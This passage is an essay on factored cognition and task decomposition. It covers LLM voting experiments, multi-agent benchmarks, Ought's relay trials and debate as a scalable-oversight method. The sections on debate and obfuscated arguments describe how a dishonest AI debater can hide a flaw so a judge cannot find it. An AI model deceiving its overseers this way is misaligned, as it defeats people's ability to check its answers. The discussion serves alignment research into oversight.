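The full run reached the solution without a wrong move. The model's mistakes were independent enough for the voting to work, though not completely independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong in both, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds to decide.

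Voting would not have been enough if the handoffs had lost information. If one handoff in every 100,000 had left out something essential, the chance of completing the puzzle would have been about 0.003 per cent, however reliable the votes were.

Splitting a task into small pieces also reduces the compute needed for voting. Two answers count as votes for the same option only if all their moves match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that, as a result, the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

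Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the size of each step, so the experiment tests only whether models can carry out a plan. They describe the automatic discovery of good splits as an open question. As with Korf's macros for Rubik's Cube, the interactions between the parts had been worked out before the workers began. *LEAD* (2026) applies the same one-move-per-call method to the Towers of Hanoi and to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Each call again receives a description of the board instead of the whole history.

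### Tasks that reward a split

Few practical tasks have a known strategy and a complete description that fits into 32 bits. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on several types of task. Anchan and Sen report that adding agents helped on some types but lowered performance by up to 70 per cent on sequential planning. One plausible reason is that the right early step in a plan often depends on a later one, as in the Sussman anomaly. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict when more agents would help, but it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in results.

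*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram et al., 2026) compared automatic and expert-designed splits. On most of its tasks, six frameworks that design a team automatically did worse than self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is used. Self-consistency often cost less than a tenth as much.

One task had a different outcome. It concerned the transactions of several investors, embedded in long tables of prices. An expert gave each investor a separate agent to extract the relevant data and another to do the calculations, and a fixed program coordinated them. Anchan and Sen give the scores:

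| Model | Without the expert's split | With the expert's split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0 | 96.5 |

For GPT-5, the expert's decomposition cost about 16 per cent more than self-consistency. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on this task, at roughly two to five times the cost. Many of them had several agents answer the same question instead of dividing it.

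The expert's split follows the structure of the task. Each investor's later transactions depend on earlier ones, but not on what other investors do. The agents share only the price tables, which none of them changes. This is a decomposable system in Simon's sense, and the expert knew that before the agents began. The result shows how much a good split can help, but gives little reason to think models can find one themselves.

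Anchan and Sen suggest that GPT-4o gained almost nothing because a fresh context cannot help much if a model often fails even on short texts. Stronger models won't necessarily gain more, though. Anchan and Sen also predict that the crossover will move to longer tasks as models get better at using long contexts. A model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, may be able to handle the full price tables without a split.

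In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how well several agents handle a long document when each reads a separate chunk. According to Anchan and Sen's summary, the paper attributes errors to three sources: dependence between chunks, confusion that grows with the length of text each agent reads, and combining the answers. By varying chunk size, Xu and colleagues showed that splitting helps when confusion grows quickly with length and the dependence between chunks is manageable.

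A single agent's poor performance on a long text is not enough reason to split the text. An agent listing every price in a long contract can usually find the prices in one chunk without reading the others. But when agents check a novel for contradictions, smaller chunks reduce each agent's confusion while separating more of the passages that contradict each other.

Existing software can come with both interfaces and local checks. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anyone dividing such a port among workers starts with an old version whose parts already have known interfaces. Bun also had a large set of tests written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which can check the new version because they do not depend on the language Bun is written in.

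Even so, the parts of a port can interact in new ways. Rust's compiler enforces rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory, so a choice about ownership in one file may affect every file that uses the same data. A team designing a new program, rather than porting one, would have to choose its interfaces and write its tests before it had a working version to compare them with.

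## Whether every thinking task can be split

In one sense, any thinking that a computer can do splits into tiny pieces, because a program is a long series of simple steps such as copying a number or comparing two digits. People with pencils could carry out one step each without knowing what the program was for or whether it was any good. If each step took ten seconds, they would need about 317 years of work to match one second of a computer that runs a billion instructions a second.

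The hypothesis behind factored cognition requires that workers understand their subtasks, that the interfaces be narrow enough to read in a few minutes, and that the number of subtasks be small enough to be practical. Dropping any of these requirements makes the claim much easier to defend. With unlimited workers, for example, a tree could try every possible answer to any question whose answers people can check. Workers need to understand their subtasks because alignment researchers want people to supervise the reasoning, and someone who only checks that a worker copied a digit correctly learns nothing about where the whole calculation is heading.

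### An idealised debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, studied how a judge could get a reliable answer from a tree of reasoning far too large to read. Two AI systems argue in short statements about the answer to a question, and a person who could not answer it unaided then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. In their proof, Irving et al. replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed that both debaters play perfectly.

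Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. If Alice can show it a solution, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where checking a solution is quick even if finding one is not, as with a sudoku. If Bob can then object and Alice can reply, each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. When the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

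Another example from the paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, and says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob says the second figure is false, so Alice has to split that range too, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. If Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime, the judge can check that it is 7 × 13.

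Seven halvings are enough for 100 numbers, and 1,000 are enough for all the numbers with up to 1,000 binary digits, which far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The interface stays narrow throughout because each part of the count produces one number. The judge only has to add, subtract and finally test one number. The debate can be this short because it follows a single path down the tree, and Bob chooses the path that leads to the mistake.

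Irving and colleagues also point out a close link between debate and amplification. PSPACE can be defined as the class of questions that a tree of recursive calls can answer if the tree's depth is polynomial. So in theory a tree of workers can answer any question that a debate can. But a tree 1,000 levels deep, with two subproblems for each worker, has about 10^301 workers, so the result does not show that the number of subtasks is practical.

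Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only". The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the debate reduces only the judge's work. Alice still has to know how many primes there are, and the best method the paper cites for counting them among numbers of n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

The proof also requires a question with a definite answer that small checks can settle. Chance can make such checks inadequate even in simple cases. Suppose Alice claims to have simulated 1,000 coin tosses and reports that every one came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so a judge who looks at a single toss finds nothing wrong. Bob can expose this lie by pointing to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a dishonest simulation always contains a statistic that reveals it.

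A human judge may also be worse than a simple algorithm. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may have to weigh several lines of evidence when the debate examines only one. Alice can summarise all the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the lines of evidence combine in a way as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues do not know whether it works in general.

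Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. Without that rule, it won 74.4 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore do well after seeing only a small part of the whole if opponents choose that part. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and no one had to understand an argument.

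### Ten minutes per programmer

People had a harder time in the relay trial that Ben Goldhaber led, with help from Owain Evans and others at Ought, between September and November 2018. In the trial, 103 volunteer programmers worked on tasks from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One of the simpler problems is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and code editor, and then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

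The players started 40 questions and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about 288 turns, an average of seven turns and 72 minutes per question. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per question. Only 25 questions had chains of more than five players, so many of the others barely got started.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on a question about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made a lot of progress, but in their program's record of which digits it had used so far, one line failed to mark the first digit as used. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, after nearly seven hours of work. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and by then neither was quick to read.

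A player later said that the handoffs varied widely. Some documents were ten pages long, had no clear next step, and took the full ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. In a problem about primes, for example, the program needed a fast test of whether a number was prime, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to label their notes so others could tell what to skip, and some spent their whole turn tidying up.

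Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these. They did not rigorously compare it with people working alone, and most players took part in only a few problems, which gave them little chance to develop better strategies. Goldhaber later added that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

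The relay also differed from a tree of workers, because its players worked one after another and could all read the original question and everything their predecessors had written. The results are good evidence that unstructured notes are a poor way to pass work between people, but much weaker evidence about what workers could do with carefully chosen, separate subproblems.

### Judging one step at a time

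Ought's later trial with film reviews was closer to a tree, because each judge saw only one step of an argument. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step. Ought also tested single-level arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim without subclaims. With a scoring rule tuned for single-level arguments, the judges accepted 9 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones, compared with 10 and 1 for the two-level arguments.

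The difference is far too small to show that the extra level helped, although the two-level judges sometimes had more text to read. The trial did not show that larger trees let people settle harder questions, which would have been a strong result for factored cognition.

Requiring every step to pass also makes valid arguments more likely to be rejected as trees grow. The two-level arguments had about four steps on average. If judges correctly accept a valid step 90 per cent of the time, they accept 64 per cent of valid arguments of that size, but only 12 per cent of valid arguments with twenty steps. Because Ought's judges disagreed so much, larger trees would need either much better judgements or a way to combine them that tolerates some rejected steps.

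Splitting an argument did not always make its steps easy, either. One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected it to the politics. Judges missed this gap, and the critic could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

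Other claims were true, but no short quotation could support them. One review praised a film by describing a series of small humiliations that its heroine suffers, but never called the film good. Quotations may be the wrong unit of evidence for an impression that comes from a whole paragraph, however large the tree is. The trial is also weak evidence about claims in general, because Ought's own staff chose the claims and wrote the arguments, with instructions to pick claims that suited a two-level tree.

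### One subproblem that will not split

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the relay had failed just as anyone with experience of real companies would expect. He gave his reasons in a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, which he said was harsher than his considered view.

Wentworth argues that someone who relies on factored cognition as a general strategy for aligning AI cannot choose only the problems that suit it. They have to split every subproblem that comes up, and a single one that cannot be split can make the whole project fail. If 99 per cent of subproblems can be split and a project has 1,000 of them, the chance that all of them can be split is about 0.004 per cent. Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well, so further examples of success do not answer his argument.

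This calculation is too pessimistic if workers can go back and try another split, as planners do when an outline fails. A subproblem that can't be split is also harmless if one worker can solve it whole. Amplification is part of a training scheme in which developers repeatedly train a new model to imitate the answers of an entire tree, then use that model as the worker in the next tree. One reply to Wentworth pointed out that the workers therefore get more capable each time, so a later tree may solve a problem that an early one could not. This helps only if each tree can do a little more than its workers can do alone, which is part of what Wentworth doubts.

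He also claims that problems which resist splitting are common, and gives examples from working life. He expects that a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows contract law, will usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. He had seen the same with product designers and programmers. An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten people who constantly had to explain things to one another. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which nobody would have noticed if each person had known only one part.

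Another reply was that companies exist because groups achieve more than individuals, and that start-ups that sell for large sums usually have many employees. Wentworth answered that the relevant question is whether a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the thinking. This answer is fair, but it weakens his own evidence, because companies rarely try to divide their hardest thinking into fifteen-minute pieces with carefully designed interfaces. Their difficulties are therefore not a direct test of that method.

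The last premise is that the problems of human organisations would carry over to a tree of workers who imitate humans. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was himself sceptical of such trees, thought that Wentworth had not justified this. Economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of firms and markets to the different interests of the people in them. Copies of one helpful person would share a goal, and a tree could in theory have an unlimited supply of free labour for coordination. Dai asked why these two advantages would not be enough.

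Wentworth replied that coordination is difficult even among people who want the same thing, because they don't know how much their choices burden others. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, yet spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk, until they agreed that each would pay the others a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. Each housemate could then learn what they needed to know about the others from a single number, as with the price for a kilogram of aircraft weight.

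So shared goals do not remove the need for information to pass between parts. But the housemates also found a narrow interface that solved most of their problem, which supports Dai's hope that willing people can design better interfaces. Wentworth also worried that a very large tree of well-meaning workers may select for persuasive mistakes if each worker is more likely to pass on a persuasive but mistaken message than a correct one.

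Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before the first relay game that ten minutes would be almost impossibly short for one of the harder problems. He was more hopeful about trees of AI workers because they can be far larger than any human organisation. After 100 rounds of training in which each worker can ask two subquestions, the model approximates a tree of 2^100 workers. And because every worker is a copy of the same model, developers have to work out a good way for workers to cooperate only once, while a company has to teach each new employee.

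Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation and thought researchers should test it with people immediately. He rejected the point about size because organisations' problems usually get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason for an enormous organisation to reverse that trend. Others expected the splits to improve once models could learn them from experience or store the ones that had worked. An early attempt by Ought to have language models produce the splits reached 30 per cent accuracy on a set of complex web questions. Today's models are far more capable, but a better score on such questions would not meet Wentworth's demand for splits that work on every subproblem.

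### Understanding that no worker has

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different objection in a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano. MIRI, the alignment research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published it with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each live for one day, start with arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the full table of second derivatives. The method has no everyday metaphor that would let someone who does not understand calculus use it in a design.

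The workers could follow simple rules that add up to an intelligent program, but then they would be like a dog trained to operate a computer it does not understand. Yudkowsky compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who produces sensible Chinese sentences by following instructions without knowing any Chinese. If the man wants to order a different meal in Chinese, he cannot make the room do it. Similarly, good people who do not understand a calculation cannot tell whether it serves a good purpose, so their intentions do not make the result safe.

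Christiano replied that his case for safety did not depend on good parts always making a good whole. He thought a system goes wrong because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak workers who did not do this, and to combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing such optimisation. He agreed that amplification could do no better than letting one person think for as long as they liked, but expected even people who worked briefly to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be split, and wanted to settle it with simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

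Checking an argument may require less understanding than Yudkowsky's example suggests. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory, an abstract branch of the subject. If both debaters accept that an unfamiliar object A has exactly one counterpart B of a certain kind, and that B has exactly one counterpart C of another kind, the judge can conclude that C is unique without knowing what A, B or C are. A worker can therefore check some steps in a subject that would take years to learn.

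Someone still has to think of the argument, though, which was the harder part of Yudkowsky's question. If a person can have an idea only while holding several difficult concepts in mind at once, and learning those concepts takes longer than a day, no worker will ever be able to have it. Written notes can pass on a definition or a result quickly, but learning to see when a result will be useful often takes years of practice. Christiano's reply gives a reason to run experiments but does not show how the workers would overcome this difficulty.

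### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could win the debate about primes because he always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they ran debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so it must contain a flaw, but neither can tell where the flaw is.

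Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Quick tests prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is extremely difficult. Suppose Alice claims that it has no such factors. If it had any, at least one would be no larger than its square root, so she splits the range up to the square root at some number X. She says that there is no factor below X and none from X upwards. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows. If Alice keeps halving the ranges, after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, nearly all of them true.

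A judge who checks a few statements is therefore likely to find nothing wrong. The same judge would find nothing wrong with a long honest argument, and Alice could attack that argument in the same way, by claiming it must have a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick with factors. They were more worried about their physics debates, where the dishonest arguments looked much like the honest ones.

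One way to build such an argument is to start with a false claim, F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because "if A, then F" counts as true in logic whenever A is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which gives four assertions, again with exactly one false, and the flaw gets harder to find at every level.

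The two assertions interact in the way that makes a problem hard to split. Each has an even chance of being true when judged separately, and neither looks suspicious. But if "A" is true, "if A, then F" must be false. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this part of the difficulty by having debaters give each answer on the assumption that the previous ones were right. An honest debater can then say that "A" has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that, if it is true, "if A, then F" has no chance. This makes the estimates consistent but does not locate the flaw.

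Small doubts about each claim can also ruin an honest argument. In two of the honest arguments about physics, the debaters had set out about 30 claims before expanding half of the tree. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, it has a 74 per cent chance of being right. At 96 per cent each, the chance is 29 per cent. Judges therefore often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of single steps, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

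They conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. Debaters limited to polynomial time can justify only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which contains questions for which someone can write out a polynomial-length proof that a fast checker can verify with the help of random numbers. If the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument, debate loses the great advantage it had in the primes example.

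Barnes and Christiano think that trees of workers face an equivalent problem. A worker may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the asker cannot always tell this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. Their evidence is worked examples and experience from the debates, not a systematic count of how often experts fail to find the flaw. Still, it gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis even when workers are careful and their notes are clear. Long experience with similar cases may justify an expert's 90 per cent confidence in an answer, even though nobody could write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check.

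### Arguments that survive small errors

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial answer in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to say which is wrong. To win, Alice has to pick a subclaim for which his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

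In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each of Alice's two statements an even chance of being true. Whether or not the judge treats these estimates as independent, they make Alice's overall claim unlikely. Alice can prove an estimate wrong only if she knows more than Bob about where the factors are, and the trick worked because neither of them knew. If she could reliably find errors in his estimates, Bob could use the same information to improve them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win without much more computing power than the dishonest one.

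The main assumption is stability. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only a small change in the probability of its conclusion. Without stability, Bob could defeat an honest Alice by rating each of her subclaims slightly too low, with errors too small for her to prove. For example, if her argument has 100 independent steps, all certain and all necessary, and Bob rates each at 99 per cent, the conclusion drops to 37 per cent and she loses although she is right. An honest Alice therefore has to find a stable argument for her claim.

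Suppose instead that a conclusion needs at least 60 of 100 independent observations to be correct, and about 90 are expected to be. Lowering each observation's probability of being correct by one percentage point reduces the expected number from 90 to 89, which hardly affects the conclusion. This argument tolerates small errors, as predictions for Simon's well-insulated rooms do. In the argument with 100 necessary steps, small errors combine to have a large effect, as the cubicle's thousand weak ties do.

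An argument can be easy to split but impossible to make stable, at least if the workers may be slightly wrong. The parity problem has a narrow interface because it needs only one bit from each worker, but a small doubt about every digit leaves the answer almost completely uncertain. Repeating measurements or adding independent evidence can make some arguments more stable. But a long mathematical proof normally needs all of its steps, so it remains stable only if the estimates for single steps are extremely accurate.

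The proof also concerns the two debaters' best strategies, and developers would still have to train models to find them. One researcher admired the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively, and noted that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had said the same. They have identified a kind of argument for which the problem goes away, but nobody has shown that the questions people most want answered have such arguments.

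## How to tell whether a problem will split

Someone with a particular problem only needs to know whether that problem can be split. Six tests can help, though each sometimes gives the wrong answer. Planning a three-day conference can illustrate them. An organiser might divide the work into programme, rooms, catering, travel and publicity.

### Tests before the work starts

The most direct test is to change the answer to one part and count how many other answers have to change. The organiser could take last year's conference, move the main dinner from Tuesday to Wednesday, and see which other bookings would have had to move. If changes to the programme affect everything else but changes to the other parts affect nothing, the programme is a hub. If every part affects several others, the parts may interact too strongly to separate. For existing software, propagation cost is a rough version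 of this count.

The count ignores how much information each tie carries, which in the parity problem is only one bit. Random changes can also miss a tie that seldom matters. If a tie shows up in one change out of fifty, ten random changes will miss it 82 per cent of the time, so the organiser should also try changes that look likely to cause trouble. The test also starts from a complete answer, which nobody has for a new kind of problem.

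A second test, which needs no finished answer, is for the organiser to write the full brief for each subproblem and check whether the briefs get shorter as the subproblems get smaller. Suppose the whole conference takes 3,000 words to describe and is split into ten subproblems. If each brief takes 400 words, the workers read 4,000 words in total. If each takes 2,500, they read 25,000, and each worker has to understand most of the conference to do a tenth of the work.

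Short briefs can be misleading, because a writer who doesn't know about an interaction will leave it out. The briefs for the two halves of the manual were short because nobody had thought to mention units. It helps to give the brief to someone who knows nothing about the rest of the problem and note what they ask. Long answers are a less reliable warning than long briefs. Two workers might each return a string of a million digits, but if the asker only needs to know where the strings differ, other workers can compare them a few digits at a time.

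The organiser should also ask whether anyone can check a part before the whole is finished. A local check lets workers correct mistakes early, just as a click at each correct dial setting helps a thief open a safe. The organiser can test the check on parts that are known to have failed in the past. If most of them pass, the check is testing for the wrong thing. Even a check that rejects all of them may miss conflicts between parts, since two sessions can each have a good plan that requires the same hall. A problem can sometimes be split without a check if the workers are reliable enough. If twenty workers are each right 99.5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are all right about 90 per cent of the time.

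If the parts do interact, the organiser can fix the decisions they share and repeat the count. Once the dates, venue and budget are settled, the catering may no longer affect the travel. But almost any problem separates once enough decisions are fixed, and each fixed decision multiplies the number of cases to solve. The organiser should also try more than one value for each decision, because sessions that may never compete for space in a large venue all need the same hall in a small one.

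### Tests on a small part of the work

Repeated rework is a sign that the split is wrong. If each correction forces r further corrections on average, and r is below 1, then ten initial corrections lead to this many in total:

10 / (1 − r)

The total is 20 corrections when r is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the corrections don't stop on their own. The trend is therefore more informative than the number of corrections. A team that makes 40 corrections in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third is converging, while one that makes 15 every week may be undoing its own work.

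Some rework, such as replacing a speaker who cancels, has nothing to do with the split. Some is useful, as in published solutions to Rubik's Cube, which all disturb pieces that were already in place. Little rework can be a bad sign if the workers see too little of one another's parts to notice conflicts.

The last test is a small trial of a handoff. Several people each do the first half of a task and write a summary. Each then does the second half, and so does a new person who has only the summary. If the newcomers do much worse, the summaries are leaving out something important. Anchan and Sen measured handoff loss with language models this way.

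A trial can easily be too small. If 80 per cent of those who continue succeed and 60 per cent of newcomers do, each group needs about 80 participants for a good chance of distinguishing this difference from luck. The comparison can also hide a loss caused by the handoff, because newcomers are fresh, while those who continue may be tired or, if they are language models, slowed by a long context. The results of a handoff at one point in a task are weak evidence about handoffs at other points, where there may be more to pass on.

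### Finding the best split

All these tests judge a split that someone has already proposed. If the interactions are known, a computer could instead search for the best one. A common way to score a split is modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. It rewards clusters with more links inside them than chance would produce. In a graph with m links, a cluster with L links inside it, whose members have D link ends in total, contributes:

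L/m − (D/2m)²

The score of a split is the sum of its clusters' scores. For example, two triangles joined by one extra link have seven links in all. Treating each triangle as a cluster scores 0.36, while putting all six points in one cluster scores 0. Dividing the points into three linked pairs, one of which is the two points joined by the extra link, scores 0.08.

The best split of two triangles is easy to find, but Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns a number puzzle into a graph. For example, the puzzle might be to divide the numbers 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 into two sets with the same total. The graph has two large groups of points, and every point in a group is linked to all the others in that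 group. It also has one point for each number, with that many links to each group. In the best clustering, the two groups stay whole and separate, and the number points are divided between them so that the totals match. Finding that clustering therefore solves the puzzle, and such puzzles are very hard when there are many numbers.

*The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) reports that finding a split whose score is within any constant factor of the best is also NP-hard, although fast methods can do this for certain networks in which a few points have very many links.

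Finding the treewidth of a graph is hard too. Stefan Arnborg, Derek Corneil and Andrzej Proskurowski proved in 1987 that it is NP-complete, and Bonnet later showed that even approximating it can be hard. The problem stays NP-complete when each decision is linked to only three others, according to *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs (and related results)* (Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023). So the best place to divide a problem can still be hard to find even if its designer links each decision to only a few others.

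These worst-case results matter less for factored cognition than they might seem to, because workers can only use small separators. In 1996 Hans Bodlaender published a method for finding these in time proportional to the size of the graph, for any fixed small treewidth. But the method needs the complete graph, and for many problems nobody can draw it before the work begins.

### Interactions that appear during the work

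In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. They include a definite test for solutions, a way to represent every state and move the solver might consider, and an accurate account of what each action would do in the real world. The solver must also be able to obtain all of this with a practical amount of computation and search. A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features.

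His main example is an architect designing a house. The architect has no definite test for a good house and no complete list of possible shapes and materials. The client supplies a budget and some needs, but the architect thinks of most other requirements only while working. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. Working on the heating reminds the architect to consider the indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and how much heat the walls let through. By then, designing the heating is a fairly well-structured problem, although designing the whole house is not.

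Simon points out that this way of working tends to neglect the relations between subproblems. The architect may forget the reasons for an early decision and later undo it. The finished house may then violate a requirement that the design met earlier, and the architect may never notice. Some relations become visible only in a model of the house, so an architect who applied the tests on the first day would miss them.

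The same thing happened when the British navy designed a battleship, according to an account by Sir Oswyn Murray that Simon quotes from about fifty years earlier. About fourteen departments helped to settle the final details, and each group of experts had a clear task, such as placing the guns or the propellers. Murray wrote that overlaps between the departments' requirements generally became apparent only when the drawings were more or less complete. The departments settled these conflicts at round-table conferences, where everyone could see which compromises would harm the ship least.

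Simon argued that a computer could solve ill-structured problems by alternating between working on the current subproblem and checking the state of the design to retrieve anything from memory that has become relevant. An architect does both, but in factored cognition, the worker who knows something relevant may have finished before the design reaches the point where it matters. One critic compared this to presenting a report at a meeting and leaving before someone says something that would have reminded you of an important fact. New workers could review the design after each round, but they would need to be able to read enough of it to notice the problem.

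Experienced architects also change the division itself as they work, which isn't possible with a test applied only once. Akin (1987), in *Expertise of the Architect*, describes how they adjust a problem's structure, both overall and in its details, depending on how well the work is going.

### A different description of the same problem

Whether a problem splits also depends on how someone describes it. Two identical pendulums hang side by side with a strong spring between them. Let x and y be how far each has swung to the right, and let x″ and y″ be their accelerations. For small swings, and with suitable units and a suitable spring:

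x″ = −x − 4(x − y)

y″ = −y − 4(y − x)

Each equation contains both positions, so a worker who has only one pendulum can't predict its motion. If the first worker changes the answer for x, the second has to recalculate y. But adding the two equations gives one that contains only the sum of the positions, and subtracting them gives one that contains only the difference:

(x + y)″ = −(x + y)

(x − y)″ = −9(x − y)

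One worker can now calculate the sum and another the difference without exchanging information. The difference swings three times as fast as the sum. Whoever asked can add the two results and halve the total to get x, then subtract the difference from the sum and halve that to get y. The spring is as strong as before, and the problem would still split if the spring were a hundred times stronger.

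Similarly, a worker could calculate one of the four temperature patterns in Simon's building alone, even when the wall leaks too much heat for anyone to study the rooms separately. The separation is exact in these examples because their equations are linear. When the pendulums swing widely, their equations are no longer linear, so the sum and the difference affect each other.

A good description can also make a problem easy without dividing it. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) tells how the Dutch physicist Simon Stevin worked out when weights on two slopes balance. Stevin drew a closed loop of equally spaced balls over a triangular block with a long slope and a short, steep one. The loop can't start turning by itself, because it would then turn forever. The part hanging below the block is symmetrical, so cutting it off doesn't disturb the balance, and the balls left on the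 long slope must balance the smaller number on the short one. The hanging part was not in the original question, and a worker given only one slope would have had no reason to add it.

Each new part of the pendulum problem involves both pendulums, so someone who sees only one pendulum is unlikely to think of the sum. As with Korf's macros, finding the description may require seeing more of the problem than any later step does. This matters less for problems that come in many sizes, because a worker could study a complete small case, such as two pendulums, and pass on a rule for larger ones. A problem that occurs only once may have no small case with the same structure.

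### How people choose subgoals

People divide everyday tasks without calculating anything like a treewidth. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they choose subgoals that keep both the solution and the planning short. Someone going from work to the post office may first head for a familiar café on the way because this takes less thought, though the route might be slightly longer. The paper's model adds the number of places on the route to the time spent searching for it, and a good set of subgoals keeps this total low across all the trips a person might make.

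A subgoal's value depends on how a person searches. For example, someone in a ring of four rooms wants to get from room A to room C, on the opposite side. If they choose each door at random, they need four moves on average. If they insist on reaching room B first, they need six on average, three to reach B and three more to reach C, because they often wander into C before finding B. Correa and colleagues found the same effect in a larger grid, where a subgoal halfway to the goal slowed random search but helped two systematic search methods.

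The researchers tested the model on 30 maps of eight places, picked at random from the 11,117 possible connected maps of that size. Of the 952 people who finished the experiment, they kept data from the 806 who navigated reasonably well. Each person first made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones, and could see only the links from their current place. Between trips, they sometimes saw the whole map. They then answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals.

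Correa and colleagues' model predicted the answers better than two rival theories based on finding the best way to group the places. A simpler rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, predicted them better still. People may use something like this rule as a shortcut, since it usually gives the same subgoals as the full model.

People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.29), and knowing the map well may explain both. When several shortest routes were available, participants had taken one that passed through their chosen subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The 2023 published version of *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* acknowledges that the results depend heavily on participants' reports of their own subgoals.

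Participants had also explored the whole map before they chose. The experiment is some evidence that people can find sensible subgoals in a small problem they know well. It doesn't test whether they could do so after seeing only a small part of a large problem.

### What a split costs

The same kind of accounting applies to dividing work among people. In an online discussion of factored cognition, one participant suggested judging a split by the total effort it requires, including time spent writing the inputs and any work that several people repeat. By that measure, a narrow interface is only one of several ways to save effort.

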